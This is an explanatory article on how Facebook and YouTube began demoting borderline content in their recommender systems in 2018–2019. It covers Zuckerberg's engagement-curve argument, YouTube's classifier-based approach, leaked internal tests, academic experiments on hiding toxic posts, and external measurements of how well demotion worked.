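# Borderline content downranking at Facebook and YouTube, 2018–2019

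## What did Facebook and YouTube change, and why?

Borderline content is material that comes close to breaking a social media platform's rules without breaking them, such as a photograph just short of nudity or an insult just short of hate speech. On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, wrote that his company would show such posts to fewer people. On 25 January 2019 YouTube, Google's video site, said that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos containing misinformation that could harm viewers. Each company changed its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees, rather than proposing to delete the material.

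The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, describes about two years of criticism that put pressure on both companies before each announced a policy of downranking borderline content. Critics objected that the sites hosted conspiracy theories and false news and also recommended them to people who had not looked for them. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" for suggesting ever more extreme videos, whatever topic a viewer started from.

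### Ranking, demotion and removal

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes how Facebook ranks the more than a thousand posts waiting for each user every day. The system gathers every new post from the user's friends, groups and pages, checks each for known problems, and uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. A final pass breaks up runs of the same kind of post, such as several videos in a row.

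Likes, comments, clicks, shares and time spent all count as engagement, the measurable reactions that people have to content. In simplified form, the score of a post for one user is

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where each P is a predicted probability and each weight w sets how much that reaction counts. This weighted mix is the ranking objective, the quantity that engineers build the system to maximise. The company chooses the weights, and the choice matters. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report on leaked Facebook documents, recounted that Facebook at one time counted an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" as five likes.

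Facebook's managers say they want long-term value for the user. Nobody can observe that directly, so the system optimises a measurable proxy. YouTube has changed proxies more than once. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building its recommender system, describes the changes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Clicks were misleading because a tennis fan might click on what looked like Wimbledon footage and get a man in his bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. Later it added surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and a model that predicts the ratings of everyone who did not answer.

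These changes apply to content that the platform allows. The policy line is the boundary between what it allows and what it removes. Demotion, also called downranking or reduction, lowers an item in the feed or in recommendations without removing it, so followers and anyone with the link can still find it.

Gillespie distinguishes several ways to do this. A platform can keep an item out of the pool of candidates, so the system never recommends it, however far the user scrolls. It can leave the item in the pool but lower its score, so it still appears for users whose history matches it very closely. It can also apply either measure only to some users, for instance by age or region.

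### Zuckerberg's argument

Facebook had already said in May 2018 that it was limiting the spread of clickbait and sensationalism because its users disliked them. Six months later, Zuckerberg gave a different reason in a note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. An email file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) preserves the text. He made the same case that day on a press call, and Facebook (2018) published the transcript.

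Zuckerberg began by observing that people, left to themselves, engage disproportionately with sensational and provocative material, a tendency tabloids have relied on for more than a century. On Facebook, he wrote, posts drew more engagement on average the closer they came to the policy line. The company's researchers had found this pattern in almost every category of content, including photographs with revealing clothing or suggestive poses and posts that were offensive but fell outside the company's definition of hate speech. It seemed to hold wherever Facebook drew the line. Zuckerberg gave no figures and described no method, and YouTube later disputed that the pattern holds on its own service.

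Zuckerberg wrote that people react to such posts "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." If users click on posts and then regret it, engagement is a poor proxy for what they want, and Facebook has a reason to intervene. It would need a different reason if users were glad to have seen the posts, because ranking by engagement would then serve them well. Zuckerberg identified clickbait and misinformation as the company's main concern and as the content users most consistently complained about despite engaging with it.

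Ranking by engagement also gives publishers who want readers a reason to post borderline content, because the system distributes most widely the posts that barely comply with the rules. Zuckerberg called this a "basic incentive problem". His inference from what the ranking rewards is plausible, but he offered no evidence about how publishers actually behave.

Zuckerberg granted that moving the line to ban more content is sometimes worth considering, but he claimed that engagement rises as content approaches the line "no matter where we draw the lines". If so, a stricter rule only creates new borderline content just inside the new boundary, which draws the same extra engagement. If engagement instead peaked at some fixed degree of offensiveness, a strict enough rule could cut off the peak, and the argument against banning borderline content would be much weaker. Gillespie, who is not convinced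 by Zuckerberg's claim, calls it "a very specific theory of culture and taste".

To change publishers' incentives, Facebook planned to train models to detect borderline content and to distribute a post less the closer it came to breaking the platform's rules. Publishers would then lose readers by moving closer to that limit.

Two graphs accompanied the note. Both run from harmless content on the left to prohibited content on the right, with the policy line between them. In the first, which Zuckerberg called the natural engagement pattern, engagement rises as content approaches the line. In the second, which shows the situation after the intervention, it falls. Gillespie remarks that the figures look mathematical but plot no data and only illustrate the argument. Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on safety at platforms, applies the first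 curve to feeds in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (2022). If predicted engagement tracks actual engagement, he points out, the share of harmful posts should increase toward the top of the ranking, and each reaction to such a post teaches the system to supply more.

Zuckerberg wanted the change to reach beyond the feed. In his note, he suggested that the same pattern might apply to the groups people join and the pages they follow, and that divisive groups could increase polarisation even if groups in general did not. He therefore planned to reduce the distribution of borderline content in every system that recommends things to join. On the press call, he spoke of "rearchitecting" these systems along with the feed. He also promised a setting for users who wanted to decide for themselves. Facebook would show fewer borderline posts by default, but users could change this because the posts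 broke no rule.

That last point was also his public reason for leaving the posts up. He told reporters on Facebook's call that the company did not want to ban content that did not cross the line, because it wanted to give people a voice, but "we want less of that stuff in the network." Gillespie, who talked informally with staff at five large platforms, also heard less noble reasons: demotion attracts fewer accusations of censorship than deletion, and it lets a company act against material that is hard to define or changes quickly. Gillespie adds that the company can keep earning money from the users who seek such material out.

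### A toy example

In this example with invented numbers, a feed has three posts to rank for one user. For each post, the system has a predicted engagement score and a probability p that the post is borderline. The probability comes from a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category. The system demotes posts by multiplying each score by (1 − 0.8p).

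| Post | Predicted engagement | p | Multiplier | Score after demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 6 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 5.04 |
| C | 10 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.80 |

Ranking by engagement alone puts C first, then B, then A. After demotion, the order is B, A, C, and the user may not scroll far enough to see C.

Banning C would also have put B on top, with its original score of 6, so the two policies give the same top post for this feed. They differ when publishers respond. If C's publisher writes a milder post, D, with a predicted engagement of 8 and a p of 0.6, it is just tame enough to escape the ban. Under the ban, D goes straight to first place because only engagement counts. Under demotion, D scores 8 × 0.52 = 4.16 and stays behind B. The publisher therefore gains by approaching the line under a ban but not under demotion, which is Zuckerberg's point about incentives.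 Massachi makes the same point by comparing a ban to a small dam across a stream that still runs downhill, so the water finds a way around it.

Errors also do less harm with demotion than with a ban. If the classifier's estimate for C is accurate, there is a one in ten chance that the post is not borderline. A ban would silence its author completely despite that chance, while demotion leaves the post up for the author's followers.

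However, this result depends on the strength of the penalty. If the factor is 0.3 instead of 0.8, C scores 7.3 and still ranks first by a comfortable margin. C falls behind B only when the factor exceeds about 0.51. More generally, a penalty reverses the incentive only if it grows proportionally faster than engagement as posts approach the line.

According to Nieman Lab, leaked documents show that Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says the cuts ranged from 50 to 90 percent and that Facebook set no upper limit on a score.

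As in the toy formula, the size of a real demotion can vary with how confident the system is in its prediction, according to *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) by Meta, formerly Facebook. It can also vary with how often the poster has broken rules before. The classifier is therefore as important as the formula. Gillespie reports that Facebook seems to have reused the classifiers it already had for removal, taking down posts with very high scores and reducing the distribution of those that scored a little lower. The classifiers' quality varied by subject. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that Facebook's systems found 96 percent of the nudity it removed before any user reported it, compared with 52 percent of the hate speech. Human reviewers, whose decisions help train such systems, were wrong in more than one case in ten.

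### YouTube's version

YouTube published its plan ten weeks after Zuckerberg's note. Fortune (2019) read it as a reply to a BuzzFeed News investigation, which had found that the site's "Up Next" panel was still suggesting conspiracy videos and material from hate groups to people who had searched for ordinary news. *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* (2019) first discussed clickbait and viewers tired of seeing too many cookie videos, then gave three examples of what YouTube would recommend less: videos that promote a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, videos that claim the earth is flat, and videos that make blatantly false claims about historic events such as the 9/11 attacks.

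YouTube said the change would affect less than one percent of the content on the site. It did not say which videos those were, and it declined to elaborate when The Daily Beast covered the story. At first the change would apply only in the United States and only to a very small set of videos. It targeted non-subscribed recommendations, which are recommended videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to. Search results and recommendations from subscribed channels were exempt.

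This exemption distinguished YouTube's change from Facebook's plan. Facebook's feed consisted largely of posts from friends, groups and pages that users had chosen, so demoting posts there reduced what people saw from those accounts. YouTube changed only its own recommendations. It also gave different reasons in its January post, citing a better experience for viewers and its responsibility to them, without mentioning creators' incentives or a curve of engagement.

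YouTube had used this technique since 2011, when, as Goodrow recounts, it built classifiers to find racy or violent videos and stopped recommending them. In 2015 it noticed sensationalist tabloid content on users' homepages and began demoting it. A year later it stopped recommending videos that were likely to show minors in risky situations. In 2019 it also began to assess whether a video misinforms people, which is much harder for a machine to judge than whether a video is racy.

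To get that judgement, YouTube first hired outside evaluators to watch videos and rate them according to public guidelines. Gillespie found that these guidelines are the same manual Google gives to the people who rate its search results. The evaluators had more time per item than ordinary content moderators, and YouTube encouraged them to look things up. *YouTube vs. Conspiracy Theorists*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, describes a questionnaire about whether a video contained, among other things, conspiracy theories, urban legends or contradictions of scientific consensus. Goodrow lists the broader considerations: whether the content is inaccurate, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm.

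Each video in the sample received up to nine opinions, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019). Some subjects required certified experts, such as medical doctors for claims about particular treatments. YouTube then used the evaluators' consensus to train a classifier to predict how they would judge videos they had not seen. By the end of 2019, its models were processing hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The classifier scored how likely a video was to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation, and the recommender system demoted any video the classifier placed in that category.

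Unlike YouTube's other signals, the evaluators' judgments do not depend on how viewers respond to a video. Better measures of satisfaction would not have been enough, because a viewer may give a flat-earth video five stars. Goodrow concedes this, and says that the company's responsibility to society can take priority over clicks, watch time and surveys. Zuckerberg had justified demotion partly by what users said they disliked, whereas YouTube was prepared to demote some videos that their viewers liked.

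### The first year

Mark Sargent, a well-known flat-earth promoter, saw his views drop sharply as soon as the change began, according to WIRED's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* (2020). YouTube's engineers released more than 30 refinements to the system over the following months. During 2019 the company extended the programme to the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, and then began work in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By December YouTube was reporting a 70 percent fall in the time US viewers spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

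*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019) presented the changes Facebook announced in April 2019 as part of a strategy the company had followed since 2016: remove content that breaks the rules, reduce the spread of problematic content that doesn't, and inform users about the rest. Facebook would now lower the distribution of an entire group if its members repeatedly shared items that independent fact-checkers had rated false. It also added a signal called Click-Gap, which compares the clicks a website receives from Facebook with the site's place in the web's network of links. If a site was very popular on Facebook but few other sites linked to it, Facebook would treat the mismatch as a sign of low quality, because the site's audience may come from the feed rather than from any standing elsewhere.

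Instagram, which Facebook owns, took an approach closer to YouTube's. It began keeping inappropriate but permitted posts off its hashtag pages and out of Explore, where users discover accounts they do not follow. A sexually suggestive photograph, for example, would still reach the poster's followers. An Instagram spokesperson told Quartz that the company would be stricter about what it recommended in those places, and Quartz traced the policy to Zuckerberg's note.

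Most of the April measures for Facebook itself dealt with misinformation and low-quality websites, which the company could identify through fact-checkers or patterns of links. It had made less progress on the broad class of sensational and provocative posts in Zuckerberg's graphs. *People, Publishers, the Community*, a companion post from the same month, promised stricter demotions for publishers who offended repeatedly, but said only that Facebook was "working to understand" borderline content.

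## Does engagement rise near the line, and what does demotion cost?

Facebook does not appear to have released the research behind Zuckerberg's engagement curve. In his note, he wrote only that "our research suggests" the pattern. He was vaguer on the press call, saying that the graph showed how engagement "can roughly grow" near the line and crediting "some of our work", according to Facebook's transcript. His most specific claim, in the Dutch Ministry of Health's copy of the note, was that revealing or suggestive photographs got more engagement "before we changed the distribution curve to discourage this". Facebook had therefore begun to demote such photographs by November 2018.

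Nearly eight years later, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) still cites the note as its source for the pattern. Grüning and Katsaros complain that most public evidence on such measures comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews that give few experimental details.

Leaked documents offer some indirect support. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described a 2018 email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were going viral while his company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to break through. He blamed a change Facebook had made to the feed earlier that year to boost "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The email provides a publisher's account of incentives, which Zuckerberg's note lacked, although BuzzFeed had a stake in any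 change that cut its reach. But divisive posts can be far from the policy line, and Peretti did not address how engagement changes close to it.

### YouTube's denial

YouTube says it does not see engagement rise near the line. Neal Mohan, its product chief at the time, said in 2019 that extreme content does not drive more engagement. Goodrow, in his 2021 article for YouTube, wrote that the company had no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average than others. Most viewers it surveyed did not want such recommendations, and many found them upsetting. As an example, he wrote that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than claiming it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. He also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with placing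 no limits on them.

The flat-earth comparison does not refute Zuckerberg, because total views depend both on how often the site shows a video and on how people respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that YouTube shows a flat-earth video 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, and shows an astronomy lecture 10,000 times and gets 500 clicks. The lecture gets five times as many views even though people are twice as likely to click on the flat-earth video when they are shown it. By 2021 YouTube had also been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which would have reduced their views however appealing they were.

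A recommender system also chooses who sees each video. If it shows a conspiracy video mostly to people who like conspiracy videos, engagement per showing will be high even though most viewers would dislike the video. This is compatible with Goodrow's finding that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers.

The two companies were also describing different material and different reactions to it. Zuckerberg's examples were suggestive photographs and offensive posts, which people can take in at a glance and answer with an angry comment that counts as engagement. Goodrow's examples were mostly videos making false claims. YouTube gives weight to how long people watch, and someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail may leave after ten seconds.

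The watch-time result is harder to dismiss because it measures how use of the whole site changed when YouTube demoted a class of content. A tabloid video could draw more clicks than the videos around it and still lower watch time over ten weeks, if viewers who felt cheated left sooner or came back less often. But Goodrow did not say how many users the comparison covered or how uncertain the estimate was, and a result for tabloid content may not apply to conspiracy theories. Settling the dispute would require data on engagement per showing at several distances from the policy line, for comparable audiences, which neither company has published.

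YouTube also had reason to think demotion would cost it little revenue. Its rules already barred much borderline content from carrying ads, and many advertisers avoided the rest. Goodrow therefore counted each view of a borderline video as lost revenue.

### "P(Bad for the World)"

Facebook's own tests in 2020 were less reassuring. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that engineers and data scientists had posted on the company's internal network under the name "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability, as in the ranking formula.

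Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. The company then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed.

In early tests, the demotion made objectionable posts less visible. It also reduced sessions, the number of times users opened Facebook, a metric executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, giving this as its reason for trying something else. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

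Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never made a change to the feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent. He added that the people who had talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority. His reply does not rule out time spent as one of several reasons, and the team's summary shows that sessions influenced what the team tried next.

These experiments are the best leaked evidence of what Facebook loses by demoting posts, but they support Zuckerberg's curve only in part. They measured reach rather than engagement per showing, and a post that users call bad for the world may be nowhere near breaking a rule. The fall in sessions suggests that people came back partly for posts they disapproved of, but the model may instead have mistakenly demoted posts they liked. Roose and colleagues did not report the size of the fall, so readers cannot tell how much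 use Facebook declined to give up.

A weak penalty on many posts can lose less engagement than a strong penalty on a few. Suppose a feed sorts posts by predicted engagement, and a post with a score of 10 takes a 20 percent penalty. It falls to 8 and drops behind every rival scoring between 8 and 10. If the rivals' scores are evenly spread, each swap loses one point of engagement on average. With a 10 percent penalty, the post drops behind only half as many rivals, and each swap loses half a point on average. Halving the penalty halves the number of swaps but cuts the lost engagement to a quarter. Applying the weaker penalty to twice as many posts restores the original number of swaps with half the original loss of engagement. However, the worst posts move down less, which fits what the team saw.

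### Experiments on hiding toxic posts

Academic researchers have tested a related question by hiding toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful comments and posts likely to drive people out of a discussion. Much of this text breaks no rules, so it partly overlaps with borderline content.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them. It removed about 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies in their browsers, and the average toxicity of what they saw fell by 73 percent.

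These people spent 9.2 percent less time on Facebook and 6.8 percent less on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, though they opened it less often. They saw 27 percent fewer ads on Facebook and spent 22 percent more time on 38 other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic text may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors that do not.

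The result fits Zuckerberg's claim better than YouTube's, but the percentages come from a small group of heavy desktop users. On YouTube, the extension hid only comments, not videos, so the finding has little bearing on what Goodrow said about borderline videos. Removing anything from a feed tuned for engagement might also make it less engaging, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people in which they controlled the posts. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18 percent.

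That experiment also measured whether people minded the posts, by asking how much money they would want for reading similar ones again. There was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one on a similar subject. They wanted no more for a post with swearing than for a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. People may click on both kinds of post out of curiosity but regret only the hateful ones, so Zuckerberg's remark that users dislike what they engage with is probably true of only some borderline content.

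Grüning and Katsaros reached a different result on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses. They analysed two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after another member had reported them. By then many people had already read them, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12 percent. In the second, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. The researchers did not detect a change in visits or in how much people read or wrote in either trial.

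Filtering may be a low-risk way to make offensive content less visible, according to the Nextdoor paper. That is reasonable for Nextdoor, but the platform had very little offensive content to hide. The paper's averages imply that users without the filter in the second trial saw roughly one offensive post per 1,700 viewed, whereas the browser extension hid about one item in 14. The effect on visits was not significant, but the paper's figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2.5 percent to a rise of about 1 percent, and a large platform would care about a 1 percent fall.

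The trials also produced conflicting results on whether toxicity spreads. With the browser extension running, the toxicity of people's own posts fell by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. On Nextdoor, members who saw fewer offensive posts wrote as many of them as before. Neither trial tests Zuckerberg's prediction that authors will move away from the line once they lose readers, because the researchers changed what people saw, not how many people saw their own posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook comments that comes closer. Authors became less likely to write similar comments when Facebook removed one and notified them, but their behaviour did not change when Facebook only filtered the comment from view. A penalty can deter only authors who notice it, and a professional publisher watching its traffic is more likely to notice than someone commenting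 on a friend's post.

In a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent and use of the platform by 35 percent. Most of the drop in use may have nothing to do with toxicity, since a random feed also stops selecting posts for users' other interests, such as cricket. The drop is therefore a better measure of how much personalisation increases use than of how much demoting harmful posts would reduce it.

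### Engagement and what users say they want

Whether a fall in engagement is a loss to users depends on whether they wanted the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users on that question in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets in mixed order and asked about each tweet.

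The tweets Twitter's system picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of the answers), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked the political tweets among them less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The gap between engagement and preference that Zuckerberg described therefore appeared for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

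Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. Anger and partisanship were lower than in the ranked feed, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so the exercise cannot show what a platform could do with thousands. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a more recent test on the social network Bluesky. People saw less contentious content in a chronological feed and in one that mixed posts of differing extremity than in a feed ranked by engagement, and they still had a positive experience.

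### Changing the prediction instead

A penalty subtracts from the scores of certain kinds of posts and leaves the rest of the ranking objective unchanged. The alternative is to change what the system predicts, so that posts people regret score lower to begin with. This requires no definition of borderline content and affects every item in the feed.

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time was a change of this type, and it initially reduced views by a fifth. The company accepted the loss because a view that lasted a few seconds had never been worth much to the viewer. Watch time was also a flawed measure. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and the system would have counted those hours as a success.

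YouTube's remedy was to use its star-rating surveys to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only the time spent on videos that earn four or five stars. The surveys also ask for reasons, such as whether a video was inspiring. To check the model that fills in the missing ratings, YouTube keeps some real answers out of its training. YouTube says it follows no set formula, but the idea comes to something like

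expected valued watch time = expected minutes watched × P(four or five stars).

Suppose a gossip video would hold a viewer for ten minutes with a 30 percent chance of a high rating, and a cookery lesson for six minutes with an 80 percent chance. The gossip ranks first by watch time, but the lesson ranks first by valued watch time, which multiplies the minutes by the chance of a high rating and gives 4.8 minutes for the lesson and 3 for the gossip. This method lowers the gossip's rank without requiring anyone to decide whether it is harmful.

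Facebook moved in a similar direction on subjects it considered sensitive. In *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), it announced tests that would show some users less politics, with surveys to judge the results. In August 2021, according to the trade site Social Media Today, the company said it would give less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share a post and more to feedback such as survey answers. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal later obtained, which Election Law Blog quotes, describe an overhaul, informed by user surveys, of how Facebook promoted political and health content.

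The company then demoted all content on "sensitive" topics more harshly, according to The Washington Times (2023). This penalty was crude because it applied to posts by subject, regardless of their quality. Social Media Today, summarising the same documents, says that engagement did not rise as a result, and that publishers Facebook rated as high quality lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Facebook backed away from the most drastic option of no longer recommending any political content. Meta said its eventual changes "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want."

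Later tests at Meta suggest that survey-based ranking need not reduce use. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that predicts how a viewer would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The system modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent and low survey ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34 percent, so the model did little to reduce the content that a harmful-content classifier is meant to catch.

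Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried a different question in their 2026 paper *Retentive Relevance*, asking viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They trained a model on the answers and used it to raise or lower videos in the ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent and reported content fell by 1.36 percent. The researchers caution that so short a test cannot establish long-run value to users.

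The effect of ranking by survey answers on visits depends heavily on the question. Bakhshi and colleagues chose theirs because the answers predicted whether people would come back the next day, so it makes sense that ranking by those answers increased visits. In 2020 Facebook had asked people whether a post was bad for the world, and acting strongly on their answers reduced visits.

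## Did demotion reduce the spread of borderline content?

In June 2019, YouTube reported that its change had reduced the traffic borderline content gets from recommendations in the United States by more than 50 percent. In December, it put the reduction at 70 percent.

Surviving copies of the June announcement differ on what fell. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, on the company's main blog, gives the figure for watch time. The almost identical copy on Google's blog for India gives it for "the number of views". YouTube's spokespeople have also used both measures. Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*, a list of the company's replies to its critics, quotes them in March 2020 on a 70 percent fall in watch time and in February 2021 on a 70 percent fall in views. The two measures can fall by different amounts. If the system stops suggesting hour-long flat-earth lectures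 but still suggests five-minute clips, watch time falls much further than views.

The December figure is more precise. According to a footnote in YouTube's post, it compares average watch time from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January. It covers only watch time from non-subscribed recommendations, not from search, links on other sites or subscribed channels, so total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen much less. In a hypothetical case where 40 of every 100 hours spent on borderline videos came from non-subscribed recommendations, a 70 percent cut would remove 28 hours, reducing total viewing by only 28 percent.

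YouTube did not publish the hours behind the percentage, the videos it counted or the method it used to identify them. If it used the same classifier for counting and for demotion, neither the before nor the after figure includes borderline videos that the classifier missed. YouTube said that borderline content made up a fraction of one percent of what Americans watched on the site. Borderline content and harmful misinformation together took up less daily watch time than meditation videos. As WIRED pointed out, nobody outside the company could confirm the reported reductions without its internal data.

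### What YouTube recommended to anonymous viewers

For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) started collecting YouTube's recommendations three months before the announcement. Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid were researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Guillaume Chaslot was a former Google engineer who had helped build YouTube's recommender system. Each day their program took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and saved the first 20 "watch next" recommendations beside it. The researchers kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often that day. Over 15 months they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

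To find the conspiracy videos among them, the team trained a classifier on about 1,100 examples. It used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments. The comments carried about half the weight, and one of the most indicative words in them was "they".

The researchers then labelled 340 other videos by hand to test the classifier. Of the videos it flagged, 78 percent were conspiratorial (its precision), and it flagged 86 percent of the conspiratorial videos in the test (its recall). But they had chosen the test videos evenly across the range of scores. If most videos on YouTube score low, the classifier probably missed a larger share in actual use. The team corrected for false alarms by counting a video with a score of 0.75 as three-quarters of a conspiracy video. It didn't correct for missed videos, so its estimates are probably too low. This affects the trend less, as long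 as the classifier missed a similar share throughout.

The estimated share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10 percent at the end of 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3 percent around the start of June. The team also calculated a weighted share, which counts recommendations beside widely viewed videos more heavily because more people see them. This share peaked at almost 6 percent and reached its low in May 2019, which MIT Technology Review put at about 70 percent below the starting level. It then rose, and by the end of the study it was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube made its announcement.

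YouTube therefore reported a growing reduction during months when the weighted share was rising. Both can be true because YouTube and the Berkeley team counted different videos. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations of videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the subjects YouTube had named in January. They found none promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, although the site hosted many. YouTube still recommended videos claiming that aliens built the pyramids or that climate change is a hoax. Farid concluded that YouTube could suppress a subject when it chose to. "They use the word 'can't' when they mean 'won't,'" he told The New York Times.

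The changes were also uneven between channels. Ten channels that had accounted for more than 20 percent of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Five others rose from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. The five included Fox News and the Science Channel, and most of them mixed conspiracy theories with legitimate videos. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube had put such channels on a list of trusted sources and had therefore not demoted their borderline videos.

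Some of that rise may be classifier error. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) found 28 videos from mainstream news channels among those the Berkeley classifier had flagged. Most were about UFOs, and some looked like false alarms, such as one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". Such errors would especially inflate the weighted share if YouTube often recommended large channels beside popular videos.

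Faddoul and colleagues offered three other explanations for the rebound: creators had learned to evade the system, YouTube had replaced manual decisions with automated ones, or it had relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or less engaged. Their data are not enough to distinguish among these explanations.

The apparent size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The researchers described a "conspiracy boom" at the end of 2018, just before YouTube acted, and a boom may fade without intervention. A fall from 10 percent to 3 percent is a 70 percent reduction, but if the normal level was 6 percent, the reduction from normal is only 50 percent. The data begin in October 2018, too late to establish the normal level. YouTube's own figures may have the same problem, because they use January 2019 as their baseline.

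The decline of the ten channels is better evidence that YouTube intervened. Some decline was likely, since the researchers picked them for having the most conspiratorial recommendations, but fading interest alone is unlikely to have cut their combined share to a fortieth of its earlier level. YouTube also stopped recommending individual videos just as suddenly, including "Could Emmanuel Macron be the Antichrist?", which the team's program had recorded being recommended 764 times in December 2018 and January 2019.

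YouTube objected that the program had collected recommendations without logging in, which is not how most people use the site. It also called the choice of channels subjective. The researchers had used no account or cookies, to avoid personalisation, so their results cannot show what YouTube recommended to someone with a long history of watching conspiracy videos. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who reviewed the work for The New York Times, thought the method was valid for tracking the rate of recommendations over time but not for drawing conclusions about the effect on users.

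### A faster fall for political channels

Buntain and colleagues also describe a Queensland University of Technology report that tracked recommendations of the "Alternative Influence Network". This is a researcher's name for a set of YouTube channels, many of them far-right, that offer political commentary as an alternative to mainstream news. Their share of the recommendations in the sample fell from 7.8 percent in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4 percent in the two weeks after 15 February.

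YouTube had probably changed its system, since viewers' tastes are unlikely to have shifted that much in a few weeks. However, it had not said it would demote these channels, and many of their videos may have been neither borderline nor misleading. Four weeks of data also cannot show whether the fall lasted.

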